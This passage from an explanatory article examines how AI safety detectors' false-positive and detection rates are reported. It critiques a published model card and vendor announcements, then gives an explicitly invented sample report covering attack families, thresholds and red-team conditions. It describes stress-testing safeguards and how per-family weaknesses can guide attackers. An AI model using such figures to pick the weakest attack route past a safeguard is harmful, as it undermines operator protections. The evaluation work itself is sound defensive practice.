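| An FPR of 0.42% | Its interval, and the FPR on the buyer's own traffic or on specialist questions |
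| Validation on English prompts | Both rates in any other language |
| Two types of graphics card used in testing | How long a prompt takes |

The missing sample size matters for a figure as small as 0.42%. The exact confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 0.6% with 10,000 benign prompts, but from about 0.1% to 1% with 1,000.

The card also has no results from people trying to get past the detector, and it can't cover attacks that appeared after NVIDIA last updated it in July 2025. Because the model is open and returns a score, buyers can fill some of these gaps by running it on their own logs, but they can't do that with a developer's internal safeguards. Anthropic's announcements about Claude Fable 5, described earlier, each give only one side of the trade-off, either a detection rate without an FPR or a drop in fallbacks without a detection rate.

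### The minimum contents of a usable report

The entries on the right are from an invented report on an exchange classifier with a false-positive budget of 0.1%. They show that the necessary information takes little space.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What counts as an attack | A request for harmful help in any form, judged per exchange |
| Versions | Detector, guarded model, system prompt and prompt format, each with a date |
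| Data sources | 150,000 benign exchanges from our logs in May, split by user into calibration and test sets; 1,400 attacks in 14 families, 5 of them absent from training |
| Threshold and how it was set | 84th-highest score of 100,000 benign calibration exchanges, fixed before the test |
| Realised FPR for each benign population | Ordinary traffic 0.07% (35 of 50,000, interval 0.05% to 0.10%); university chemistry questions 2.1% (42 of 2,000, interval 1.5% to 2.8%) |
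| TPR for each attack family | Encoded requests 91% (182 of 200 separate requests, interval 86% to 95%), and so on for the other 13 |
| Missing verdicts | 12 exchanges timed out; the system blocked them, and they count as flags |
| Curve data | A file with one row per test item: score, label, and population or family |
| Red-team conditions | 40 people, 900 hours and 60,000 queries at the threshold above; participants saw when the system blocked them; one partial success, on 3 of 8 questions |

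If an operator can publish only one of these beyond the two rates, the curve data is the most useful. With the scores it contains, a reader can choose any FPR, compare the detector with another on the same items, and recalculate the intervals. The operator can leave the prompts out of the file to avoid revealing attacks.

The TPR for each attack family is riskier to publish, because attackers can learn from a low figure which family to try. An operator can reasonably share these figures with customers and outside evaluators first, then publish them after fixing the weak family. Publishing only the average is worse, because it also hides the weak family from buyers.
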